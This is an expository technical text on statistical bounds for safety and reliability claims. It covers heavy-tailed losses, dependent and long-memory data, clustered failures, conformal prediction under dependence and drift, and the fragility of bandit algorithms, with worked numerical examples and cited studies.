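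Suppose the tester has seen only trivial losses in earlier work and sets u at 1. The cut-off falls to about $18 and the margin to $0.22. The upper limit is then below the true mean in every possible record, including those in which the tester watched the system lose $10,000. The plain average of such a record would have shown a mean of $10 and alerted the tester. A robust estimate is only as reliable as its moment bound, and it can remove the observation that contradicts the bound. Anyone who reports a robust estimate for a safety claim should also report how many observations it cut and how large they were, although this check can't help when the record contains no large losses to cut.

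The bias disappears in theory because the cut-off rises with n. In practice the cut-off may stay fixed, for example when a grader scores damage on a scale that ends at 100, or when a log records every outage above an hour as "over an hour". Nekrasova and colleagues prove that clipping at a fixed level during training leaves an error that more data cannot remove, and that this error is unavoidable up to constants. A fixed cut-off also biases an estimate of the mean. For a Pareto loss with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, the true mean is 3, but losses capped at 100 have a mean of 2.8, however many runs the tester makes. The scale would have to extend to 400 to halve the shortfall.

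### Bounds that stay valid when the tester keeps looking

The margins above hold for a sample size fixed in advance. Testers often look at the results as they arrive and stop when they are satisfied. This is especially tempting when large losses are rare, because most records look clean until a large loss appears. An interval with a 5% error rate at each sample size can have a much higher chance of missing the true mean at some point during the test. Wang and Ramdas (2022), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, point out that Chebyshev intervals are certain to miss the true mean at some point if they are recomputed after every observation forever.

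A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true mean at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the tester may stop at any time and for any reason. Wang and Ramdas construct one from Catoni's function ψ and a variance limit σ². For a candidate mean m, imagine a bettor who starts with $1 and whose wealth after each observation is multiplied by

exp(ψ(λ(X − m)) − λ²σ²/2),

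where λ is a stake chosen before seeing X. If m is the true mean, the average of this factor is at most 1, for the reason that made Catoni's estimator work, so the game never favours the bettor. By an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, the wealth in such a game ever reaches 2/δ with probability at most δ/2. A second bettor stakes on the opposite side. The interval at any time consists of every m against which neither bettor has yet reached 2/δ.

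The sequence's width can shrink at the best possible rate, √(ln ln t / t) after t observations, and in the experiments the sequence was almost as narrow as those that assume sub-Gaussian data. Wang and Ramdas extend the method to losses with infinite variance, though the width then shrinks more slowly, at a rate that depends on the order of the bounded moment. *Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance* (2022) develops this case further. The bound on the variance or moment must still be known in advance. Wang and Ramdas call this a minimal requirement because no inference about the mean is possible without it.

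Their method also assumes the martingale condition instead of independence, and a variance of at most σ² given the past. The size of the noise may therefore depend on earlier results, but a fault that raises losses for weeks at a time still breaks the condition. Median-of-means relies on full independence because its proof treats the blocks as separate trials. Bubeck and colleagues say their proofs depend heavily on independent rewards, and they leave open whether similar results hold for dependent heavy-tailed rewards.

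## How much does a long record tell us when its observations depend on each other?

An average is more accurate than a single observation because the errors in different observations partly cancel. If high values tend to follow high values, the errors cancel less, and the average of a long record can be as uncertain as the average of a much shorter record of independent observations. This happens even when every loss is small and the distribution of losses is thin-tailed.

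### The variance of an average

Take n observations with the same variance σ², and let ρ(k) be the correlation between observations k steps apart. The variance of their sum is the sum of the covariances over all pairs. Each observation paired with itself contributes σ². There are n − k pairs at distance k, and each counts twice. Dividing by n² gives

Var(X̄) = (σ²/n) · [1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/n) · ρ(k)], with k running from 1 to n − 1.

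The bracket is the factor by which dependence inflates the variance, and n divided by the bracket is the effective sample size.

In a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh independent noise. The correlation between values k steps apart is 0.9^k, and these correlations add up to 9, so the variance of the sample mean is about 1 + 2 · 9 = 19 times what it would be for independent observations. A record of 3,000 observations therefore estimates the mean about as precisely as 158 independent ones. A tester who treats the observations as independent reports an interval that is too narrow by a factor of √19, or about 4.4, and the nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only about 35% of the time. Collecting four times as much data halves the error, as it would with independent observations, but it also halves the width of the interval,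 so the coverage does not improve.

Under long memory the bracket itself grows with n. The standard model is fractional Gaussian noise, a series of normally distributed values whose total over n steps has variance σ²n^(2H). Dividing by n² gives

Var(X̄) = σ² · n^(2H−2),

so n observations are worth n^(2−2H) independent ones.

| Hurst exponent H | Effective size of 1,000,000 observations | Data needed to halve the error |
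|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 4 times as much |
| 0.6 | 63,000 | 6 times |
| 0.7 | 4,000 | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 250 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 16 | 1,024 times |

At H = 0.9, the standard error after a million observations is 0.25σ, compared with 0.001σ if they were independent. An interval that assumes independence contains the true mean less than 1% of the time. In the autoregression, a million observations are worth about 53,000 independent ones, even though neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.74 in the long-memory series. The long-memory series has the larger error because its correlation persists over long distances. At 10,000 steps it is still 0.11, while in the autoregression it is practically zero. A tester who checked only neighbouring values would wrongly conclude that the autoregression was the more dangerous of the two.

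The effective sample size also depends on what is averaged, so it can differ between two measures of harm from the same log. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov, 2026) shows that a loss that varies smoothly with its inputs retains more of their dependence. For example, a loss that rises gently with temperature stays high for a whole warm season, while one that changes sharply with small differences in temperature fluctuates from day to day.

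Zaytsev and colleagues also tested the formula on records from weather, ozone and fine-particle monitoring stations. They used these records to estimate average outcomes, and a predictor's average loss, at other stations or in later years. Nominal 95% intervals that assumed independence contained the target value in 50% to 90% of trials. Replacing n with an estimated effective sample size raised this range to between 71% and 97%. Some of the remaining shortfall may come from differences between the old and new conditions, which a correction for dependence does not address.

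### Cutting the record into blocks

The variance formula gives a standard error but not a bound with a stated δ. For short-range dependence, theorists usually get such a bound by blocking, a technique that *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (2024) traces to Bernstein in 1927 and Yu in 1994. *An Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Dependent Data in Hilbert Spaces and Applications* (Mirzaei, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument for bounded observations.

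1. Cut the n observations into 2m consecutive blocks of length τ, so that n = 2mτ.
2. Put the odd-numbered blocks in one group and the even-numbered blocks in another. Within each group, a gap of τ observations now separates neighbouring blocks.
3. Treat the blocks within each group as independent. The mixing coefficient β(τ) is the largest error this can cause in any probability when two stretches of the record lie τ steps apart. For m blocks in each of two groups, the total error is at most 2(m − 1) · β(τ).
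4. Apply an inequality for independent data to the block sums, using what remains of δ after subtracting that error.

The tester now has m = n/(2τ) blocks per group instead of n observations. Longer blocks are closer to independent, but there are fewer of them. Suppose n is a million, δ is 5%, and the tester allots half of δ to step 3. If β(τ) = 0.9^τ, blocks of 121 observations are long enough, and each group has about 4,100 of them. If β(τ) = 1/τ, the blocks must be about 6,300 observations long, and each group has only 79.

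The first of these counts is far below the 53,000 that the variance formula gives for the autoregression. Mirzaei and colleagues recover much of this loss by using the actual variance of the block averages in the main term of the bound. The block length then matters mostly in a second term, which shrinks like τ/n. The tester can estimate that variance from the record, but not the mixing coefficients. Mirzaei and colleagues say that people with only one record of an unknown process choose these coefficients largely by plausibility. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumed mixing rate, just as it depends on an assumed moment bound when tails are heavy.

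A rigorous bound can also be too wide to use. In a simulation by Zaytsev and colleagues, the strict theorem gave a margin of 5.1 on either side of the estimated average loss, although the theory already limits losses to between 0 and 1. Their approximate interval had a half-width of 0.012 and contained the true value in 97% of trials, but it has no finite-sample guarantee.

### Why blocking fails under long memory

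Blocking relies on long blocks being nearly independent, but in fractional Gaussian noise, block averages have exactly the same correlations as single values. At H = 0.9, the averages of two blocks separated by a gap of one block length have a correlation of 0.63, whether the blocks contain 10 observations or 10 million. For the autoregression with blocks of 100, the corresponding correlation is about 0.000001.

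Bai and Taqqu (2015), in *On the validity of resampling methods under long memory*, study this problem for a standard class of long-memory series. The strongest correlation between two blocks of length b that start k steps apart is of order (b/k)^(2−2H) when k is much larger than b. This correlation falls only as the gap widens relative to the block length, and it falls slowly. For the block averages above to have a correlation of 0.01, the blocks would have to be about two billion block lengths apart. Bai and Taqqu note that such series are not strongly mixing, so β(τ) does not fall to zero as τ grows. The error in step 3 then exceeds any small δ, and the argument gives no bound.

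Long memory can also change the shape of the error's distribution. The average of many independent observations with finite variance is approximately normal, which is why a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Suppose a system fails whenever a hidden, normally distributed load with H = 0.9 is too high. The error in the observed failure frequency is still approximately normal, but it shrinks only in proportion to n^(−0.1).

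If the system instead fails whenever the load is too far from its average in either direction, failures are uncorrelated with the load but correlated with its square. Their correlations fall like k^(−0.4) rather than k^(−0.2), so the error shrinks faster. But in the limit the error follows the skewed Rosenblatt distribution, so the multiplier 1.96 is wrong even if the standard error is right. If H were below 0.75, the same failures would have no long memory and the limit would be normal again. Bai and Taqqu say that it is often difficult to tell from the data which limit applies.

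Subsampling partly solves the problem of judging an estimate's error when observations depend on each other. The tester recomputes the estimate on every stretch of b consecutive observations and uses the spread of the results, suitably rescaled, to judge the error of the full estimate. Bai and Taqqu prove that, for the class of processes they study, dependence between stretches does not invalidate this method as the record grows, however strong the memory, as long as b grows more slowly than the record length n. The better-known block bootstrap, which joins randomly chosen blocks into artificial records, can fail because it destroys the dependence between blocks. But the proof for subsampling applies only in the limit of ever longer records, so a tester cannot use it to determine whether a given record is long enough.

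Longla and Peligrad (2018), in *New robust confidence intervals for the mean under dependence*, construct intervals from an estimate that remains approximately normal under long memory. In its simplest form, their method averages a small random selection of the observations. Random selection adds an independent, well-understood error, and the selection must be small enough that this error is much larger than the one from long memory. For a million observations at H = 0.9, that means using far fewer than 16 of them. Longla and Peligrad acknowledge that very long memory may require a very large sample.

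Giving recent observations more or less weight than old ones does not help much. Moldavskaya (2026), in *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization for Machine Learning under Long-Range Dependence*, proves that, over a wide range, weights that follow a power of time leave the exponent of the learning error unchanged. They affect only the constant in front, which the best weights improve modestly.

### A clean record may cover one quiet spell

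Clustering undermines the rule of three directly. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe how software failures can cluster when successive inputs trace a path through a region that the software handles badly. They use a model with two parameters: x, the overall failure rate, and λ, the probability that another failure follows a failure. The probability that all n runs pass is

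(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1).

Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of runs, and a tester will claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% if 3,000 runs pass without a failure. If failures are independent, the system passes all 3,000 runs 5% of the time, so the tester makes the false claim no more often than the confidence level allows. With λ = 0.9, failures come in clusters of 10 on average, and the system passes 74% of the time, so the tester makes the false claim in 74% of tests. The tester makes it in 22% of tests with λ = 0.5 and in 97% with λ = 0.99.

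A correct bound for λ = 0.9 would be about 1% instead of 0.1%, because the bound depends on the number of chances for a cluster to start. The effective sample size from the variance formula would give a bound of 1.9%. The correlation between neighbouring runs is again about 0.9, so 3,000 runs count as 158 independent ones, to which the rule of three is then applied. This bound is too high because the variance also reflects how much the clusters differ in length, which has no effect on whether a record is clean. An effective sample size that is right for a standard error can therefore be wrong for a zero-failure bound.

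A record with no failures cannot show how often one failure follows another. Salako and Zhao therefore let assessors state how strongly they doubt independence and then compute the most pessimistic conclusion that fits those beliefs. They conclude that assuming independence can make such assessments extremely optimistic.

The dependence in this model is still short-range, and ten times as many clean runs would justify the original claim. Long-range dependence is much worse. Suppose a fault occurs once in 6,000 runs on average and makes six runs in a row fail, so the failure rate is again 0.1%. The gaps between faults could be memoryless, so that a fault is equally likely to occur at any time, or they could follow a power law with α = 1.2 and a minimum of about 1,000 runs, which gives the same average. In the power-law case, a test of n runs (n > 1,000) that starts at a random time is clean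 with probability of about (1/1.2) · (1,000/n)^0.2.

| Length of test | Clean if failures are independent | Clean if quiet spells are memoryless | Clean if quiet spells have α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 runs | 5% | 61% | 67% |
| 30,000 runs | practically never | 0.7% | 42% |
| 300,000 runs | practically never | practically never | 27% |
| 3,000,000 runs | practically never | practically never | 17% |

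In the last column, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take about 1.3 billion clean runs. The number is so large because a few very long stretches without failures take up much of the time, and a test that starts at random is likely to fall inside one. The correlation between failures in this system falls as k^(−0.2), which corresponds to H = 0.9. Each run's outcome is still only 0 or 1, so the heavy tail is in the waiting times between failures.

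The effect does not depend on this particular construction. *Persistence of Gaussian processes* (Dembo and Mukherjee, 2015) studies how likely a normally distributed process with positive correlations is to stay below its average for a whole period T. With short memory, the logarithm of that probability falls in proportion to T. With long memory, it falls only like T^(2−2H) · ln T. At H = 0.9, making the period ten times as long roughly doubles the size of the logarithm instead of multiplying it by ten. If failures occur only when the process is well above its average, periods without failures are even more likely.

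### Rates for learning algorithms

A running average is itself a simple learning algorithm, because after the k-th observation it moves 1/k of the way from its old value towards the new one. Stochastic approximation generalises this rule. An algorithm that looks for the point x* at which some function F is zero, but sees F only with noise η, updates its guess by

x_(k+1) = x_k − β_k · (F(x_k) + η_k),

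where the step size β_k shrinks like 1/k. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, has this form. Chandak, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation*, derived the first error bounds for the general scheme that hold after a finite number of steps under either kind of noise. They assume that F pulls the guess towards x* at least in proportion to its distance.

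In the classical case, where the noise has finite variance and mean zero given the past, the mean squared error after k steps falls like k^(−1). If the autocovariance of the noise falls like h^(−δ′) at distance h, with δ′ between 0 and 1, the mean squared error falls like k^(−δ′). For fractional Gaussian noise, δ′ is 2 − 2H, so the rate is the same as for a plain average. If the noise has only p finite moments, with p between 1 and 2, the mean squared error may be infinite. The mean p-th power of the error then falls like k^(−(p−1)), so the typical error falls like k^(−(p−1)/p). Ignoring constants, a million steps reduce the typical error by a factor of 1,000 in the classical case, 100 with p = 1.5, and 4 with H = 0.9.

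The standard proof expands the squared error after each step, and long memory and heavy tails each break a different term. One term is the new noise multiplied by the current error. It averages zero in the classical case, but under long memory the current error already contains noise that resembles the new noise, so the product may not average zero. The other term is the squared noise, whose average is infinite under heavy tails. Chandak and colleagues avoid both problems without changing the algorithm. Their proof subtracts a running average of the noise from the guess and analyses the two parts separately.

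These results limit average errors. Markov's inequality can turn them into confidence bounds, but the margin then grows like a power of 1/δ, as in Chebyshev's inequality. The results also treat the two threats separately, since the heavy-tail theorem assumes independent noise and the long-memory theorem assumes finite variance. But Chandak and colleagues say that noise in large systems of interacting agents, such as electricity markets and wireless networks, is typically both heavy-tailed and correlated over time.

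### Heavy tails and dependence together

Some existing results allow both heavy tails and short-range dependence. In *Concentration of General Stochastic Approximation Under Heavy-Tailed Markovian Noise*, Agrawal, Maguluri and Zubeldia (2026) prove confidence bounds for noise with two parts. One part depends on a system that moves randomly among finitely many states, and the other may have any unbounded distribution but must average zero given the past. If no random step can push two guesses further apart, the error's tail is at most about three times as heavy as the noise's, but otherwise the error's tail can be far heavier. For averages with infinite variance, *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) shows that subsampling works in large samples, but its proof requires strong mixing, which rules out the long-memory series above.

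Results are weaker for noise that combines heavy tails with long memory. *Stochastic approximation with long range dependent and heavy tailed noise* (Anantharam and Borkar, 2012) establishes when algorithms converge under such noise. According to Chandak and colleagues, it gives no finite-time rates.

Heavy tails and long-range dependence can compound each other's effect on a plain average. *Marcinkiewicz Law of Large Numbers for Outer-products ...* (Kouritzin and Sadeghi, 2015) reviews a theorem by Louhichi and Soulier about series in which each value is a weighted sum of independent heavy-tailed shocks. If the shocks have tail index 1.5 and a shock j steps back has weight j^(−0.9), the theorem guarantees that the error of the average after n observations shrinks almost as fast as n^(−0.23). The rate would be n^(−0.33) with the same tail and no memory, and n^(−0.40) with the same memory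 and finite variance. Over a million observations, these three rates reduce the error by factors of about 25, 100 and 250.

Kouritzin and Sadeghi's own theorem covers products of two such series, including squares, when the shocks have finite variance but their products may not. The convergence rate then depends only on the worse of the two threats, because multiplying out the sums separates them. Long memory appears only in the products of shocks from different moments, and the heavy tail only in the products of shocks from the same moment. Whether the threats compound therefore depends on which quantity the tester averages. Both theorems describe the limit as the record grows indefinitely, and neither gives an error probability for a record of fixed length.

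## Do conformal prediction's coverage guarantees survive dependence?

A heavy tail can make an average loss very hard to bound, because the average depends on the size of every loss. Conformal prediction uses only the ranking of past errors by size. It gives a set of answers meant to contain the right one, which may be tomorrow's electricity demand, a patient's diagnosis, or the number of outputs a language model will produce before an unsafe one.

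### Split conformal prediction

The most common version is split conformal prediction. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, give a recipe that works with any model:

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Choose a score that measures how badly an answer fits the model's prediction. For numbers, this is usually the absolute error.
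3. Compute the scores of n further observations, the calibration data.
4. Choose a target miss rate r. The cutoff is the k-th smallest calibration score, where k is (1 − r)(n + 1), rounded up.
5. For a new case, include every answer whose score is no larger than the cutoff.

With 99 calibration observations and a target miss rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest error, and the set is an interval that extends that far on either side of the prediction. If the cutoff's rank, k, is larger than the number of calibration observations, n, the cutoff is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. A miss rate of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 calibration observations.

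Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give a short proof of the coverage guarantee. It assumes that the n calibration scores and the score of the new case's true answer are exchangeable and have no ties. The new score is then equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks. The set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is among the k smallest, which has probability k/(n + 1). The choice of k makes this at least 1 − r.

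The proof does not use the size of the scores. Multiplying the largest calibration error in the example by a million would not change the cutoff. Heavy tails therefore do not reduce coverage, but they make the misses larger. If the errors follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of $1, the cutoff for 90% coverage is about $4.64, and the errors in the missed 10% of cases average about $14. For 99.9% coverage, the cutoff is $100 and the errors in the missed cases average $300. If α is 1 or less, the average error among the missed cases is infinite, although the coverage is still exactly what the user chose.

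Coverage is also an average over easy and hard cases. Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, note that coverage may be much worse than the target for hard cases. A method that covers 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones has 90% coverage if one case in ten is hard.

### Why dependence costs little on average

Observations that arrive over time are rarely exchangeable. Stocker and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who calibrates during a calm market and then faces a volatile one. Volatile days cluster, so the new errors are not random draws from the calibration errors. Yet in their simulations of series with short memory and a stable distribution, plain split conformal prediction came very close to its 90% coverage target.

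Oliveira and colleagues proved that the method keeps nearly its full coverage when the data are mixing. They use the blocking argument from the previous section to bound how far the cutoff can be from its ideal value. Ignoring logarithms, the lost coverage is at most about √(τ/n) + 2β(τ). Here β(τ) is the mixing coefficient at a gap of τ observations, and the user may choose τ to minimize the bound.

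Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, found that the true loss is usually much smaller. For a model that was trained on separate data and predicts each case from that case's features alone, they replaced the square root by τ/n. The argument repairs the exchangeability proof instead of bounding the cutoff's error:

1. Delete τ consecutive observations from the record, so that two pieces remain, the second of which ends with the new case.
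2. Swap pieces of the same two lengths, so that a calibration observation comes last instead. If the process forgets its past within τ steps, the pieces are nearly independent and the swap changes any probability by at most 2β(τ).
3. Deleting τ scores moves any other score's rank by at most τ places out of n.
4. The new score therefore behaves almost like a score picked at random from the whole record, and a randomly picked score is among the lowest 90% with a probability of 90%.

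Suppose n is 10,000 and the mixing coefficient β(τ) is 0.9^τ. With τ = 73, the new bound limits the coverage loss to at most 0.8 percentage points, so a nominal 90% method covers the next case with a probability of at least 89.2%. The square-root bound gives about 8 points. If the mixing coefficient falls only like 1/τ, the new bound gives 2.8 points. Barber and Pananjady also proved that their bound cannot be improved by much, since at a 90% target some series have a coverage loss nearly a quarter as large as the bound allows.

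Dependence makes the cutoff less accurate, but the average loss of coverage is small. The cutoff is too low for some calibration records and too high for others, and the resulting coverage errors mostly cancel when averaged over records.

Both theorems need a process that mixes, and some simple short-memory series do not. In one such series, each value is half the sum of the previous value and a coin flip scored 0 or 1. Its correlations halve at every step, but the binary digits of each value record every earlier flip, so a value in the distant future determines today's exactly. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) report in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* that both coverage bounds are vacuous for this series. They instead measure dependence by how much changing one random shock moves a later observation. With this measure, they prove that coverage approaches its target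 for the coin-flip series and for some series with long memory.

### Coverage over one deployment window

These theorems describe average coverage over many hypothetical calibration records, but an operator has only one record and one period of use. The fraction of cases covered in that period is the realised coverage. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, study how far it can differ from the target when the method works as designed.

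If the observations are independent, the standard error of the realised coverage is approximately

√( r(1 − r) · (1/n + 1/m) )

for n calibration cases and m cases in use. The first fraction comes from the error in the cutoff and the second from chance during the period of use. With 1,000 of each and a 90% target, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so coverage of 88% would be unremarkable. A longer calibration record reduces only the first part.

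Short-range dependence multiplies this standard error by a constant. In one of Zhai and colleagues' simulations, which used a series whose volatility rises and falls over time, the constant was about 2. A test that assumed independence raised false alarms 32% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Estimating the standard error from averages over blocks lowered the rate to 5.6%, with half a million observations for calibration and another half million for use.

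For long memory, they assume that the forecast errors are normally distributed and are weighted sums of past shocks. A case is a miss if its error is too large in either direction, so misses behave like the failures in the previous section that occurred whenever a load was too far from its average. There are three regimes, which depend on the Hurst exponent H of the forecast errors:

- Below H = 0.75, the misses have short memory. The error in realised coverage is approximately normal and shrinks like n^(−1/2).
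- At H = 0.75, the error is still approximately normal but shrinks more slowly, like √(ln n / n).
- Above H = 0.75, the misses have long memory too. The error shrinks like n^(−(2−2H)), and its limiting distribution is a combination of Rosenblatt variables instead of a normal one.

Zhai and colleagues simulated each regime with 2^20 calibration cases, about a million, and as many in use. They compared three tests of whether realised coverage was consistent with the 90% target. The first is the block bootstrap from the previous section. The second uses a normal distribution whose variance allows for correlation over nearby steps. The third, block sampling, is their own. It repeatedly calibrates on a short stretch of the calibration record and measures coverage on the next stretch, then rescales the spread of the results to the full length using an estimate of the memory's strength. Since the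 90% method was working correctly in every simulation, each test should have rejected the target in 5% of simulations.

| H of the forecast errors | Width of the central 95% range of realised coverage | Rejections, block bootstrap | Rejections, corrected normal test | Rejections, block sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 points | 5.58% | 5.71% | 5.24% |
| 0.75 | 1.1 points | 13.00% | 12.87% | 4.27% |
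| 0.9 | 9.7 points | 44.35% | 43.77% | 5.65% |

In the last row, realised coverage ranged from 84.3% to 94.0%. With independent observations, the range would have been about 89.9% to 90.1%. An operator could therefore calibrate on a million cases, apply the method correctly to another million, and get prediction sets that miss the true value in nearly 16% of them instead of 10%.

At H = 0.9, the two standard corrections did worse as the data grew, although they improved in the other two regimes. The bootstrap's false alarm rate rose from 32% with 4,096 calibration cases to 44% with a million, because its estimated range shrank faster than the true one. Block sampling's rate fell from 13.9% to 5.65%. The proof that block sampling works covers only normally distributed errors from a process that does not change, and only in the limit of long records.

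Zhai and colleagues also applied the method to hourly electricity demand in New England. They fitted a correction to published day-ahead forecasts on data from 2023, calibrated 90% intervals on 2024, and used them throughout 2025. The intervals covered 91.2% of the 8,760 hours. Under a test that assumes exchangeability, the expected range is 89.1% to 90.9%, so the test rejects the 90% target. With block sampling, the range is 84.4% to 93.5%, and the test does not reject the target.

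The width of the range is uncertain because the paper's two estimates of the memory disagree. The estimate used for the rescaling corresponds to H ≈ 0.87, while a separate analysis of the same forecast errors gives a median H of 0.63, which lies in the first regime. The lower value would narrow the range to roughly 87% to 92%. The observed coverage is inside both ranges, so the conclusion holds. But the wider range also includes 85%, so a full year of hourly data could not have revealed a 50% increase in misses. Bank supervisors face the same difficulty when they count the days on which losses exceeded a bank's limit.

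### Weighting recent data more heavily

All the results above assume that the distribution stays the same. When Stocker and colleagues shifted the mean of a simulated series by one standard deviation of its noise just after calibration, the coverage of split conformal prediction fell from 90% to about 84%.

One remedy is to give recent calibration scores more weight. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, replace the ordinary cutoff by a weighted one, with weights that the user fixes in advance. Their theorem has no assumption about the data. It limits the lost coverage to

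the sum over calibration observations of wᵢ · dᵢ,

where wᵢ is observation i's share of the total weight, and dᵢ is the most that any probability can change when observation i and the new case trade places. For exchangeable data every dᵢ is zero, so the weights cost no coverage.

A common choice is to multiply the weight by a factor ρ for each step into the past. If the observations are independent and their distribution moves by at most η per step, the lost coverage is at most 2η/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and η = 0.0001, this is 2 percentage points. If the distribution instead changed abruptly k steps ago, the bound is ρ^k. With ρ = 0.99, the loss could be as much as 90 points 10 steps after the change, 37 after 100 steps and 5 after 300. The method therefore guarantees almost no coverage just after a sudden change, when the user most needs it.

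Faster forgetting limits how low the target miss rate can be. With ρ = 0.99, the total weight never exceeds that of about 100 observations, however long the record is, so the cutoff is infinite for any target miss rate below 1%. A target of 0.1% requires ρ above 0.999, and after an abrupt change it then takes about 6,900 steps for the bound on the extra misses to fall to 0.1% as well. Barber and colleagues point out that when the target miss rate is very low, an added loss of this kind can substantially increase the risk of error.

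The weights can help much more than the bound suggests. Barber and colleagues predicted the electricity transferred between two Australian states over two and a half years in the 1990s. With a 90% target, unweighted intervals covered 85.2% of cases and weighted ones covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the data, the unweighted intervals covered 89.9%, so the shortfall came from the order of the observations.

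The user cannot compute the bound from the data, because the dᵢ are unknown. Choosing the weights requires some prior idea of how the distribution changes. Barber and Pananjady note that strong dependence between neighbouring observations can make the dᵢ large even when the distribution does not drift. The theorem is therefore better suited to drift than to strong dependence.

### Adjusting the coverage level online

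Gibbs and Candès use feedback instead. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, keeps a working miss rate r_t and updates it after every case:

r_(t+1) = r_t + γ · (r − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the working rate and widens the next set, while a success narrows it slightly.

The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. Once r_t falls below 0, the set contains every answer, so a miss is impossible and r_t rises again. Once it exceeds 1, the set is empty, so a miss is certain and r_t falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Over any T consecutive cases, the updates add up to γ times the difference between the target number of misses and the actual number. Since r_t can't move by more than 1 + 2γ in total, the fraction of misses is within

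(1 + 2γ)/(γT)

of the target. This holds for any data whatever, including data with heavy tails, long memory or sudden changes.

With γ = 0.005, as Gibbs and Candès use, the bound is 202/T. This keeps the miss rate within about 2 percentage points of the target over any 10,000 cases and within about 20 points over any 1,000. Over 200 cases the bound exceeds 100 points, so even 200 straight misses would be consistent with it. If the working rate is 10%, the method can miss 23 times in a row before its prediction set expands to include every possible answer. The method also requires the true answer after each prediction, which is unavailable if a failure goes unnoticed.

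Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the volatility of share prices. They examined 12 stocks and showed results for four on which the fixed method clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over windows of 500 trading days, stayed within the range expected from independent misses. This is much better than the theorem requires, but coverage can still be poor for a month without changing a two-year average much.

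A method can meet a 90% long-run coverage target exactly and still be useless, for example by returning every possible answer in nine cases out of ten and no answer in the tenth. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) makes the general point that long-run coverage neither rules out such vacuous solutions nor ensures reliable coverage at any individual time. Gibbs and Candès's later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), offers some protection over shorter periods, but its bound depends on how much the distribution shifts and on a smoothness assumption.

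Heavy tails matter again in a popular variant that raises or lowers the cutoff by fixed amounts instead of adjusting the miss rate. Its long-run guarantee requires that scores never exceed some ceiling B, and the bound on surplus misses grows in proportion to B. A single enormous error causes only one miss. But if typical errors jumped from $100 to $1 million and stayed there, and the cutoff rose by $0.90 after each miss, the method would miss more than a million times before it caught up. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) lets the ceiling grow as a power of time, though its guarantee then holds only in the limit.

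Strict control of the long-run miss rate can also make individual predictions worse. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, consider methods whose miss rate after T cases must be within a constant times T^(−b) of the target, whatever the data. If the data are independent, the number of misses in 10,000 cases has a standard deviation of 30 even for a perfect method with a 10% miss rate. To keep the count much closer to 1,000 than that, a method must make some prediction sets too wide after too many misses and others too narrow after too few. Gui and colleagues prove that this distortion is unavoidable when b exceeds 1/2. The fixed-step method above has b = 1, so its coverage keeps oscillating even when the environment doesn't change.

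For b up to 1/2, they construct a method that uses ordinary split conformal sets and overrides them only when the number of misses is about to leave the permitted range. On independent data, its coverage at each moment is as accurate as that of split conformal prediction, up to a constant factor. But with b = 1/2 and a constant of 1, the permitted range after a million cases still allows 1,000 surplus misses, which could all occur in a row.

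## What happens when a learning system acts on a bound that is wrong?

A learning system that acts on a wrong bound may struggle to discover the error, because it uses its bounds to choose what to try next. An option that looks bad after a few unlucky results gets few further trials, so the data that would correct the error arrive very slowly. A tester who only reports a wrong bound can still discover the mistake, because new results keep arriving whatever the bound was. If a learning system uses its bounds to decide which actions are safe, the error may not show until an action has caused harm.

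### How a few unlucky rewards can ruin a whole run

Theorists usually judge bandit algorithms by their expected regret. In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved that any algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem of a given type must try each worse arm at least a certain multiple of ln T times in T rounds. Popular algorithms that reach this limit include KL-UCB, a version of UCB whose margins fit the assumed type of reward distribution, and Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best given the data so far.

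Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that reaching the limit has a price. For normal rewards, and for most other continuous ones, the regret of every such algorithm satisfies

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for x between a small power of T and a fixed fraction of T. This is a power law with tail index 1, cut off at T. The rewards can have thin tails and the algorithm's assumptions can all be correct, and the regret is still heavy-tailed.

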